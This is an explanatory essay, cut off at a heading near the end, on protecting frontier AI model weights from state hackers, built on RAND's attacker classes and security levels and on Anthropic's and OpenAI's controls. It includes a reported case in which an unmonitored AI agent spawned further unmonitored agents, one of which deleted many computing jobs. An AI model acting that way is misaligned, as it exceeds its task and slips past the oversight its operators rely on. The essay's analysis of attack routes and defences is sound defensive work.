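# Quick Security Measures for AI Model Weights and the Strongest State Attackers

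## Attackers, security levels and where the leading AI developers stand

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic produce them by training on very large amounts of text and other data, a process that can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model. Protecting weights from theft has become its own branch of computer security. The possible thieves range from lone amateurs to the intelligence services of the largest states.

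Developers can put some protections around their model weights within months, but other protections take years because they depend on chips, buildings or staffing arrangements that do not exist yet. Specialists disagree on whether the quicker ones do anything against an intelligence service that has made stealing a particular model a top priority, or stop only criminals and less determined spies. Most of the terms used in this debate come from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with long ties to national security work.

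### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) puts the weights of leading models in the range of terabytes and predicts that they will grow. A trillion numbers at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized portable drive but is a conspicuous amount of data to move across a company's network. The report describes this size as an advantage for defenders because it makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent.

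A thief who has the weights file needs nothing more from the developer, because running a model is a calculation on its weights that works the same way on anyone's machines. RAND named two remaining requirements. The first is computing power, which it priced at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. By comparison, it cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The second is the architecture, the layout into which the weights fit. Many employees know it, an engineer can leave with it memorized, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

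Most of the developer's controls don't apply to a stolen copy of a model, because user accounts, filters on dangerous requests and monitoring for abuse run on the developer's systems. The developer also can't recall or disable the copy. By 2024, RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

### Five attacker classes and five security levels

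RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted hostile operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. They then described five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the attacker class of the same number. Later papers have used these definitions for other purposes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the figures for OC1 and OC3 to model cybercrime, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the definition of OC2 in full. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard built around OC5.

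| Class | Typical attacker | Resources for one operation | Aim of the matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | Limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely thwarts amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely thwarts most opportunistic professional attempts |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, industrial spies or a disgruntled employee | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | SL3: likely thwarts syndicates and insiders |
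| OC4 | Leading state agency on an ordinary operation | Above the OC3 class and below the OC5 class | SL4: likely thwarts most standard operations of this kind |
| OC5 | Leading state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years, up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations |

The claims in the last column become less certain towards the bottom. RAND says a system at SL4 will "likely" stop most standard state operations, but only that a system at SL5 could plausibly be claimed to stop most top-priority ones. Theft therefore remains possible even at the highest level.

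Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. RAND also asked for more independent layers of defence against stronger attackers, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A strong attacker will already have ways through some of the layers, often using a zero-day, a software flaw that has no patch because those who could fix it don't know about it.

RAND offered these benchmarks as a rough calibration and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Describing a company as "at SL3" is a judgement about how its defences compare with the benchmarks, not a certification.

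### Standard and top-tier state operations

In RAND's scheme, a standard state operation (OC4) is an ordinary job for a leading cyber agency. The most capable countries can run more than 100 of these a year. A top-tier state operation (OC5) is one of the handful that such a country prioritises above nearly everything else, with a dedicated team that studies a single organisation and builds tools specifically for that target. The same agency runs both kinds, so a defender cannot infer the class of attack from the country alone. For example, China would be an OC4 attacker to most of the companies it spies on, but an OC5 attacker to the few targets its leadership has singled out.

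An OC5 attacker has a hundred times the people and a thousand times the budget of an OC3 attacker, with OC4 in between. The higher classes can also use more kinds of attack. RAND listed 38 attack routes, or distinct ways to reach the weights, such as stealing a password or recruiting an employee. Eight were likely out of reach for OC1 to OC3 and feasible for OC4 or OC5.

Much of the disagreement about quick protections comes from failing to distinguish standard state operations from top-tier ones. Better login security may stop a standard operation, which has other targets to turn to, without stopping a top-tier one. The claim that "states always get in" may be true of the handful of top-tier operations and still false of the hundred or more below them.

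Those hundred matter in their own right. RAND estimated the feasibility of a single operation, and its researchers warned that repeated attempts raise the odds that one of them works. In an invented example, if each of twenty independent standard operations had a one in twenty chance of stealing the weights, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 64 per cent. A defence could remove most of that risk even if it did nothing against OC5.

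A developer can also go from facing standard state operations to facing top-tier ones without any change in its defences, because the class of operation depends on how much a state wants its model weights. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their security standard chiefly for a developer close to fully automating AI research, because they reasoned that rival states would then have strong incentives to steal its models or stop it from building them. A developer cannot tell which class of operation it will attract, and that class may change within a year or two.

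The evidence about OC5 is thin. RAND's experts largely agreed about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do but disagreed about OC4 and OC5. Many of the national security experts among them said that the great majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. Estimates of what these operations can do rest on the judgement of people who have seen some of them, and outsiders have little evidence to check it against.

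### Quick and slow measures

A quick measure is a protection, such as making staff log in with physical security keys, that a developer can have working within months using existing products and without rebuilding its data centres. A slow measure takes years because it depends on new hardware, purpose-built facilities or new staffing arrangements. Partial hardening means that a developer has adopted the quick measures but not the slow ones.

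Quick measures roughly correspond to the levels up to SL3, and slow ones to SL4 and above. Up to SL3, RAND's lists consist mostly of commercially available products, stricter policies and more capable security staff. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points and calls for dedicated hardware, which may mean changing how data centres are set up. Some controls are exceptions. An effective insider programme is an SL3 control but can take a long time to build, and a ban on unauthorised devices is an SL4 control that a company could announce within a week. After six months of hard work, a developer would therefore have controls from a mixture of levels.

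The slow measures are slow mostly because they depend on other people's schedules. Thiergart and colleagues, whose draft comes from a non-profit task force with members from the AI companies, point to construction, procurement and the security features of AI chips. Chip makers need years to develop such features, and a customer who gets involved late has no influence over the design. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Doing so in six months would require years of preparation, so it would not count as a quick measure.

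RAND generally advised developers to put mature versions of one level's controls in place before investing in the next level. But it said developers that need to climb several levels in a few years should start the slow measures early and in parallel. A developer can therefore work on its current level's controls and the slow measures for higher levels at the same time, at least if it has enough money and skilled staff.

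### RAND's verdict on SL5

RAND's researchers wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". Several components on their list still needed development, including a tamper-resistant device that could run a model for outside users without exposing its weights. They expected a developer would need help from the national security community to put everything in place.

RAND appears not to have revised that statement. The only revision noted in the study, from June 2024, added acknowledgments, corrected formatting and extended an appendix. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapted the framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, which are harder to secure than a file, and kept the alignment with five classes of attacker.

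People close to the subject still treat SL5 as a goal. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, the first author of the 2024 study, proposes a national programme to reach it. The target dates in the draft standard of March 2026 are still two or three years away. The draft thanks OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security for their contributions, without implying that they endorse all of it.

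### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. The fullest retelling is Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) also places them there, while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, places both below SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the story.

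Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council at the White House and has examined how both companies protect themselves, told the *Financial Times* that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She called that level well below what is needed to protect against a highly capable state such as China. She did not distinguish between a standard Chinese operation and a top-tier one. A developer at SL3 is one level short of protection against the first and two levels short against the second. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser and one of the experts RAND thanks for contributing to its 2024 study, said the companies' spending on security does not match what they say about the risks of AI. She thinks they could do much more and that the government should require it.

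Anthropic disputed the characterisation of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. The objection has some force, because outsiders cannot see many of the controls that distinguish SL3, such as how few people can access the weights, what internal monitoring detects and whether decoy systems would expose an intruder. An outside reviewer could easily miss defences that a company keeps quiet about, but could also miss lapses. The lack of access therefore makes the rating less certain without showing that it is too low.

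In any case, the objection affects whether Anthropic is slightly above or slightly below SL3, but barely changes its distance from SL5. According to Faisal, Anthropic conceded in its August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. The company also said that state attackers with novel chains of zero-days were outside the scope of its current safeguards, and that no other frontier developer met the bar either.

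Other evidence supports this, though none of it is an audit. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Breaking into a company falls far short of stealing its weights. Still, RAND assigns ten people to an OC3 operation, and a developer securely at SL3 should be difficult for a team of only three to break into.

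Both companies seem close to the most security that quick measures can provide, though they still have some of those measures to finish. RAND's experts disagreed about how much protection this would give them. Their opinions about the upper levels ranged from the view that SL3 would suffice against every attacker to the view that no system could ever be a significant hurdle for an OC5 operation.

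### The two positions

The case for quick measures is that even an operation with a thousand people and a billion dollars has limits, and the state behind it has other uses for both. Each route a developer closes removes a cheap or quiet option. The remaining routes tend to require a rare software flaw or a recruited employee, and an operation that depends on either takes longer, can fail, and may leave detectable traces. Delay is useful in itself because weights stolen a year late belong to an outdated model. If each theft takes more money and people, a government may also settle for one developer's model instead of several, or use its best team elsewhere. Supporters need only show that quick measures make theft less likely or delay it by a worthwhile amount, not that they make the weights safe. The work also remains useful if the slow measures arrive later, because those too depend on access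 control and monitoring, whose importance was one of the few points on which RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed.

Sceptics argue that a thief needs only one open route, once, and that no later improvement can undo the theft. Strong defences against one category of attack don't make up for a gap in another, so a developer that closes 30 of RAND's 38 routes may only change which route a top-tier operation uses to steal the weights. Such an operation can exploit unknown flaws in the commercial products that developers use for quick defences, and it has years to place or recruit an insider. RAND's researchers judged it infeasible to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf solutions, and quick measures are off-the-shelf almost by definition. Added expense that looks large to a company is small for an attacker with a budget of up to $1 billion,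 seeking a prize that a government may regard as decisive. If executives or ministers mistake partial hardening for protection and go ahead with a more dangerous model as a result, the strongest attackers will have about the same chance of success as before, and something more valuable to steal.

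## Which defences can be in place within months, and what they leave open

### The routes RAND mapped

The benefit of closing attack routes depends on which ones a developer closes. RAND sorted its 38 routes into nine categories. Fifteen routes are ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code (four), misusing existing accounts (four), breaking the system that checks those accounts (four) and going around the main defences (three), for instance by finding a less protected copy of the weights. Of the other 23, seven involve physical access to equipment, from a planted device to a military takeover. Five work through people, for example by bribery, extortion or placing a job candidate. Another five are specific to AI systems, three go through suppliers, and three cover eavesdropping and access to isolated networks.

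RAND included an attack route only if its researchers found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts said it had happened out of public view. Its interviewees then scored how feasible each route was for each attacker class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score estimates the chance that a single operation could carry out the attack and get closer to the weights, even if stealing them required other attacks too. The estimate covers whether the weakness is likely to exist and whether the attacker could exploit it and would be willing to, given the cost and risk. RAND treats any score above 1 as feasible. The scores are rounded and represent the rough centre of expert opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes.

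These scores can't show how well quick measures work against a state, because RAND asked its experts to assume the victim was an average technology company at SL1, with only the protections that nearly every company has. If a state scored 5 for tricking employees into giving up passwords, that score would apply to attacks on such a company. The state might be much less likely to succeed against a developer with better log-in security.

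RAND's lists of defences are more useful here. RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest security level meant to stop attackers who could use the route it blocks, though it also weighed other factors, such as the need for several layers. A defence that first appears at SL4 therefore tends to block an attack that RAND's experts thought only a state would attempt.

### Limiting copies and access

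Anthropic has published three accounts of its quick measures. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes early versions of several. The *Risk Report* (2026) from February explains ten controls in a sentence or two each. Anthropic's August report lists the same ten, according to a security blogger's post about it, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

A developer can start by finding every copy of the weights and moving them all to a few closely watched servers, so that attackers can't steal a forgotten or less protected copy. RAND made this step part of SL2 and called it a prerequisite for many other protections, because a developer can't guard a copy it doesn't know about. Anthropic also uses technical rules in its cloud accounts to stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the protected area.

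The measure is practical only if the business can operate with few copies. Anthropic sold Claude Opus 4.6 directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a model that runs in another company's data centre needs a working copy there. Anthropic requires outside partners to have equivalent controls, but ai.rud.is reports that the company expects weight security to get harder, partly because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security is uneven.

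Giving fewer people access leaves a thief with fewer accounts to steal and fewer employees to recruit. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights, though this measure isn't one of its ten controls. Automated accounts matter because a thief can also use credentials held by software. Anthropic did not state how many accounts kept their access.

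Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggested easing the trade-off between security and access with restricted interfaces, which let researchers work with a model without being able to copy its weights. These interfaces protect the weights only if their code has no serious flaw and the few people who can still reach the weights directly are trustworthy.

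Two-party approval prevents any employee from reaching the weights alone. At Anthropic, anyone who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation, and the permission expires automatically. This makes a single stolen account much less useful to a thief.

The main weakness is that the second person may approve requests out of habit. Anthropic found a similar problem in its staff's review of commands proposed by AI coding agents, which appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. The company thought this was probably because reviewers had grown careless when almost nothing they checked was malicious. People may check requests for access to weights more carefully because they are rarer and more serious, but nearly all of those requests will be legitimate too.

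### Limiting what leaves and what runs

An egress limit caps the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It addresses the last step of a theft, so it can help even after an intruder has defeated every other control. In 2025 Anthropic called its version preliminary and more experimental than its other measures. The company said building it had forced staff to learn how data flowed out of its systems, which improved detection. It expected the caps to eventually become so low that an intruder would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected.

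An egress limit, which caps the output of systems with access to the weights, depends on legitimate traffic being small compared with the weights, no uncapped path existing, and someone reacting to alerts. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and only slightly inconvenient, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. Both groups could be right about different companies, because the protection depends on how tight a cap a company's normal work allows.

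Allowing only approved programs to run on staff computers closes the most common route for malicious software. Anthropic claimed only that this control, together with its detection software, blocks "less sophisticated malware". The control depends on the approved programs being sound, so it does little against an unknown flaw in an approved browser or a tampered update from a trusted supplier. RAND placed strict approval of programs at SL4, and it is one of the few higher-level controls that a developer can adopt in some form without new hardware.

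A related control lets only company-managed devices log in to the systems that hold the weights. A company can keep its own machines up to date, but has little control over what its staff run at home. According to RAND, the breach at LastPass, which makes a password manager, began on an employee's personal computer, through a flaw in media software that the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier.

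### Log-ins, sessions and logs

A hardware security key is a small device that proves an employee's identity only to the genuine website, so the owner of a fake log-in page gets nothing to reuse. RAND placed these keys at SL2, and they are among the cheapest protections on its lists. They don't help if an intruder already controls the employee's logged-in computer, because the intruder then doesn't need the password.

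Short-lived credentials limit the damage in that case. Anthropic makes its most powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour, so a stolen session soon stops working. Its systems also reject sensitive operations from outside approved networks, even when the credentials are valid. The company separates its more and less sensitive systems so that an intruder in one cannot easily move to another. These controls force a thief to work quickly and from inside the company's own network.

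Central logging with alerts collects records from across the company in one place, where software checks them for unusual patterns. Staff need it to notice when another control has failed, but it blocks nothing by itself. It works only if the logs cover everything important, an intruder cannot alter them, and someone investigates the alerts.

Full monitoring coverage is difficult. ai.rud.is recounts a case from Anthropic's August report in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The employee's AI use was neither logged nor covered by automated monitoring. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. This was a gap in the monitoring of AI agents, and the logs that Anthropic uses to catch intruders may be more complete. But staff discovered the problem because of the deletions,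 and a competent thief would try to avoid causing such damage.

### What Anthropic claims for its ten controls

Anthropic designed these controls for its own "AI Safety Level 3" standard, which differs in scope from RAND's similarly named SL3. In February 2026 Anthropic said its programme aimed to protect weights against most non-state attackers, such as criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company. The 2025 version of the standard covered state hackers who use broad, untargeted techniques. Both a standard state operation (OC4) and a top-tier one (OC5) would therefore be out of scope if aimed at Anthropic.

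The standard also excludes "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The exclusion therefore covers the employees a foreign service would most want to recruit. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, including those with access to the weights, so Anthropic's standard is lower than SL3 on this point.

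Outsiders can't judge how complete the ten controls are. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them in the August report and did not say which six. In the February list, it had marked only one redaction, on two-party approval. The increase could mean that more exceptions had appeared or that the company was recording them more thoroughly. There are good reasons not to publish a list of weak points, but readers know only that more than half of the controls have some limitation.

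In 2024 OpenAI described several of the same measures in its research systems, including requiring more than one person to approve access to sensitive weights and blocking outbound traffic except to listed addresses. Google DeepMind's safety framework instead recommends one of RAND's security levels for models that reach particular capability thresholds. Target levels make it easier to compare companies' ambitions, but outsiders can't tell from them which controls a company has installed.

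### How long the quick measures take

The best evidence on timing comes from Anthropic's security push, which began in early April 2026 and took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work, and Anthropic says most had done so by early summer. The company cut standing access, set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, required internal services to verify each other's identity, and retired old infrastructure.

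Anthropic's example supports the claim that a developer can make large changes within months, although the company did not start from nothing. By May 2025 it had already added more than 100 controls, and about 5 per cent of its employees worked in security or closely related jobs. Closing all the gaps in a control can take much longer than installing it. Anthropic was still working to remove exceptions to its controls at that point, and its default block on outbound traffic came about a year after it described its first limits on such traffic.

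The table's third column gives the weakest RAND attacker class likely to defeat the measure itself, rather than avoid it by another route. The descriptions of the measures and routes draw on RAND and Anthropic. In the last two columns, entries marked "J" are judgements based on the measure's design and RAND's class definitions, and the others come from the source named.

| Measure | Route closed | Weakest attacker still able to get through | Time to install |
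|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in few places | Less protected copies | OC3: an insider who can reach a remaining copy (J) | One to three months for a first search (J) |
| Fewer people with access | Stolen accounts and recruited staff | OC3: an employee who keeps access (J) | Early April to early summer 2026, within Anthropic's wider push |
| Two-party approval | Misuse of a single account | OC3: an insider whose colleague approves out of habit (J) | Two to four months (J) |
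| Egress limits | Bulk copying over a network | OC3 if the cap is loose, OC4 if it is tight (J) | Several months for a first version (J); default blocking came with Anthropic's 2026 push |
| Approved programs only | Malicious software on staff devices | OC3: a team with better than ordinary malware (J) | Two to six months (J) |
| Hardware security keys | Passwords stolen through fake log-in pages | OC3: a team that takes over a logged-in device (J) | Several weeks (J) |
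| Short-lived credentials | Later use of stolen log-ins | OC3: a team that acts before they expire (J) | Several weeks (J) |
| Central logging with alerts | Intrusions that nobody notices | OC4: an agency practised at blending in (J) | Several months, and longer for full coverage (J) |

Most of the measures could fail on their own against an OC3 attacker, but RAND expects SL3 as a whole to stop most such attackers. A team that takes over a logged-in laptop still needs a second person's approval and a way past the egress limit, and it must avoid setting off an alert. RAND's SL3 list also goes well beyond these eight measures. It includes an insider threat programme, decoy systems, frequent searches for signs of intrusion, physical sweeps for unauthorised devices, and tests by an elite outside team with access to the company's designs and code.

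Leading developers probably have many of the basic protections already. RAND noted in its 2026 study of algorithmic know-how that the lower security levels closely match industry best practice, which most of these companies might be following. If so, much of the remaining benefit would come from removing exceptions and finishing the SL3 list.

### Routes that stay open to a state

Together, the quick measures are weaker against an attacker with a supply of zero-days, because software enforces most of them, often on the same few platforms. An unknown flaw in the platform that handles approvals, log-ins and logs could defeat all three at once. This is why RAND counts only independent layers of defence. It expects capable attackers to hold several unreported flaws at any time, and even heavily examined software contains them. OpenSSL, which secures much of the internet's traffic, had 21 publicly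 reported high-severity flaws in about nine years.

A thief can get in through a developer's suppliers, which the developer only partly controls. The route may be purchased equipment, outside code in the developer's own software, or a contractor with access to information. In April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to the company's models. Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release, was reachable for about two weeks. The contractors did not get the weights, and Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of finding out, but they had reached a restricted model without any special backing. Anthropic checks outside code and buys hardware from a list of vetted vendors, but a developer can't replace its cloud providers or chip makers within months.

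People on both sides of the debate worry most about insiders, and RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Two-party approval and restricted interfaces make theft by an insider harder, since one recruit may no longer be enough. They offer less protection against a recruit who maintains the controls, or against several recruits working together. RAND also lists pressure on the company and access that the company has approved, and log-in security can't address either.

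Quick measures protect least against attacks through hardware and physical access. At SL3, RAND asks for guarded data centres and regular sweeps of the premises. SL4 adds a ban on devices near the equipment that holds the weights, and protection against the simplest ways of picking up signals that leak from it. SL5 adds stronger protection against such leaks. The experts disagreed sharply about how feasible these leakage attacks are and about large stockpiles of zero-days. They agreed much more about ordinary computer intrusion. The quick measures therefore mostly address routes that specialists understand well, rather than the less understood ones that account for most of the dispute about OC5.

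A state may also try to copy a model's abilities without taking its weights, by training a new model on its answers. RAND counts this method, called distillation, among its 38 routes, but none of the eight measures in the table closes it, because the attacker can collect the answers as a customer. Anthropic's defences include rewriting some of its models' intermediate text to make it less useful for training. The company describes its defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them. A distilled copy is only partial, so a state that wants the full model still has a reason to try to steal the weights.

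### Why the SL4 and SL5 measures are slow

RAND's measures for SL4 and SL5 address the weaknesses that the quick measures leave open. At SL4, RAND calls for dedicated hardware that enforces the limit on output and protects the logs from tampering. It also wants the security team to be able to find zero-days itself and to have experience with intelligence agencies. By SL5, all weights outside production use are on a network with no outside connection, and RAND largely stops relying on the honesty of individuals. Employees who need a colleague's approval at SL3 are supervised at SL5, as is everyone else who enters the secure area. Software and hardware at SL5 must come from the developer itself or from extremely reliable outside suppliers.

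Confidential computing uses secure chips that can keep weights encrypted while a model is running, so an intruder who controls the rest of the machine cannot read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next strategic step, but in mid-2024 RAND did not consider it ready for production use. A developer has to wait for suitable chips, install them across its data centres and adapt its software to them.

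A company can fairly easily keep a copy of the weights on an isolated network if that copy is only used internally. A commercial model has to be available to customers over the internet, and at SL5 that would require the tamper-resistant device that RAND listed as still needing development. Anthropic described its egress limits as a step towards isolated networks, which it said might eventually be necessary.

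Staff vetting is slow because it depends on investigations and on a supply of suitable people. SL4 requires an advanced insider-threat programme with occasional integrity tests, and SL5 calls for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most closely held secrets. A private company cannot grant security clearances, and it might have to move some of its best researchers off sensitive work if they failed the checks.

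Anthropic has said that it plans to complete "moonshot R&D for security" by the time its models can greatly speed up AI research. These projects are meant to find unusual ways to protect weights from the world's best-resourced attackers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) described the progress reported in August on this and the company's related goals as marginal.

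## What it means to raise the cost of theft for a state

Supporters of quick security measures often say these measures "raise the cost" of stealing model weights. This can mean that the theft would take more money, more time, or more scarce tools and skilled people, or that it would carry a greater risk of exposure. A large state has far more money to spare than specialists, so a measure can make theft much more expensive without changing the state's decision.

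### Money, people, time and exposure

Specialists often price an attack by adding up what its parts would cost to buy. RAND (2024) gives the example of $500,000 for a flaw in the Chrome browser, but warns that such sums overstate what a state pays. The state has already built its tools and trained its staff, and it can use both against many targets, so only the extra spending matters when it decides whether to attack one more developer. State cyber budgets are also large. The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and another $2.6 billion to training for them.

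For a state, hacking tools can be scarcer than money. Once a software maker learns of a zero-day, it can issue a patch, so a state that uses one against a closely monitored developer risks losing it for every other operation. The loss matters less to a state with a large supply. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo described Chinese rules that require researchers and companies with any presence in the country to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its hacking agencies. Nevo guessed that China holds dozens or hundreds of zero-days as a result. China may therefore have many for common products, but it could still have few for the particular systems that guard a developer's weights.

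It is harder for a state to add skilled people. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes a top-tier organisation as a mixture of hackers, saboteurs, surveillance and logistics specialists, and agents who recruit or deceive people. The SolarWinds campaign, which investigators attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service, suggests that such an organisation reserves its staff's time for selected targets. According to Nevo, the attackers gained hidden access to 18,000 organisations through a tampered software update, but went further into only a little over 200, with a person directing each intrusion. Most of the 18,000 probably held nothing of interest, so a shortage of staff is only part of the explanation. The shortage may also be easing, since Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes attackers using AI to work faster and with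 fewer resources.

Delay hurts a state trying to steal weights mainly because the weights lose value over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival could match a model that took $1 billion of computing for about $250 million after 16 months. If the theft took two years, the state would get a model that a rival could by then match for about $125 million.

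A state caught stealing model weights can face sanctions, a diplomatic crisis and the loss of methods it wanted to use elsewhere. The blogger Dave Banerjee adds in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a developer would tighten its security after a theft, so attackers might have only one chance, though he would not be surprised if they had many.

Developers can make theft more likely to be exposed, but only governments can impose serious penalties on the state responsible. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) argues that Chinese companies that copied US models through fraudulent accounts faced "near-zero expected cost", even after the US companies named them publicly. A government caught stealing weights might face a harsher response. If it did not, it would lose little from better detection beyond the tools it had used.

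### When a theft is worth attempting

A simple model shows how these costs interact. An attacker proceeds when

pV > C + qE

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of the weights to the attacker, C is the outlay, q is the chance of exposure and E is the price of exposure. Delay lowers V. The outlay should include whatever the attacker gives up by using its people and tools on this target.

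Ignoring exposure for now, if V is $10 billion and p is 0.5, the attempt is worth $5 billion before expenses. If quick measures raise the state's outlay from $10 million to $100 million, its expected gain falls from $4.99 billion to $4.90 billion, a drop of less than 2 per cent. To deter the state through expense alone, the developer would have to raise the outlay to $5 billion, five times the largest budget in RAND's definition of a top-tier operation (OC5).

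The table adds an exposure price of $5 billion. All the figures are invented.

| Case | p | V | C | q | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | $10bn | $10m | 0.1 | $4.49bn |
| Outlay rises tenfold | 0.5 | $10bn | $100m | 0.1 | $4.40bn |
| Higher outlay, and success less likely | 0.2 | $10bn | $100m | 0.1 | $1.40bn |
| Higher outlay, and exposure more likely | 0.5 | $10bn | $100m | 0.3 | $3.40bn |
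| Higher outlay, and delay lowers the value | 0.5 | $6bn | $100m | 0.1 | $2.40bn |
| All of these changes together | 0.2 | $6bn | $100m | 0.3 | –$0.40bn |

None of the changes deters the attacker by itself, but together they do. A lower chance of success matters more when the weights are also worth less to the attacker, because less expected gain remains to offset the risk of exposure. This favours measures that affect several terms at once, such as an egress limit, which slows the copying, gives the developer longer to notice it and makes failure more likely. The table can't show whether real quick measures could change the terms this much.

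The conclusion that money hardly matters also depends on a very large V. Nevo said that a thief with the weights skips at least hundreds of millions of dollars of work and might gain years of advantage. Banerjee is more doubtful about the value of models that are already on sale. A state such as Russia could not undercut OpenAI's prices without comparable computing power, and the weights would reveal little about how OpenAI made the model. Another government might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but perhaps not if free models were only a few months behind. If V is $200 million and p is 0.5, raising the outlay from $10 million to $100 million wipes out the expected gain even without any risk of exposure. A higher outlay could therefore deter the theft of an ordinary commercial model. Banerjee sees much more value in an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, and even a $10 billion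 outlay might not deter a state from stealing one.

The model overstates the defender's security by treating the attack as a single spending decision. An intelligence service can instead spend a little on reconnaissance and use what it finds to decide whether to continue, so a theft that looks too expensive as a whole may still be worth starting.

### The weakest route

Attackers can choose the cheapest route available, so the cost of theft is the cost of that route. Closing it raises the cost only to that of the next cheapest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer's weights can be stolen by three routes, V is $10 billion and E is $5 billion.

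| Route | Outlay | Chance of success | Chance of exposure | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen log-in | $1m | 0.3 | 0.05 | $2.75bn |
| Recruited employee | $10m | 0.3 | 0.3 | $1.49bn |
| Chain of zero-days | $40m | 0.4 | 0.1 | $3.46bn |

If hardware security keys and short sessions close the log-in route, the cheapest theft costs $10 million instead of $1 million, and any further spending on log-ins is wasted. If the developer then finds a way to stop recruitment, the minimum rises to $40 million and stays there until the developer deals with zero-days.

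A crime syndicate with $1 million can afford only the stolen log-in, so closing that route stops it completely. The state preferred the zero-days from the start because they offer the best expected gain even at forty times the price, and closing the log-in route doesn't reduce that gain. For an attacker with plenty of money, the weakest route is the one that best combines likely success with low risk of exposure, even if it is expensive. This is the main reason to expect quick measures to work well against criminals and poorly against a top-tier operation.

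The argument is weaker if the state tries more than one route, as an operation with 1,000 people could, because closing any route then lowers the state's chance of success, even if that route was not the one it would have preferred. If the three routes are independent and the state tries them all, the chance that at least one works is about 71 per cent. Closing the log-in route lowers it to 58 per cent, and closing recruitment as well lowers it to 40 per cent.

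Routes also share steps. A thief who enters with a stolen log-in and one who enters through a software flaw must both get terabytes of data out, and both may need a second employee's approval to reach it. A control on a shared step makes several routes harder, so it can make the easiest route harder when another control on a single way in would not. It won't cover every route, since an insider who can carry out a storage drive avoids a limit on network transfers, and a flaw in the system that enforces the limit may let a thief remove it. Still, the weakest-route argument is a much stronger objection to security keys, which protect one way in, than to controls close to the weights.

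### Whether rationing protects a developer

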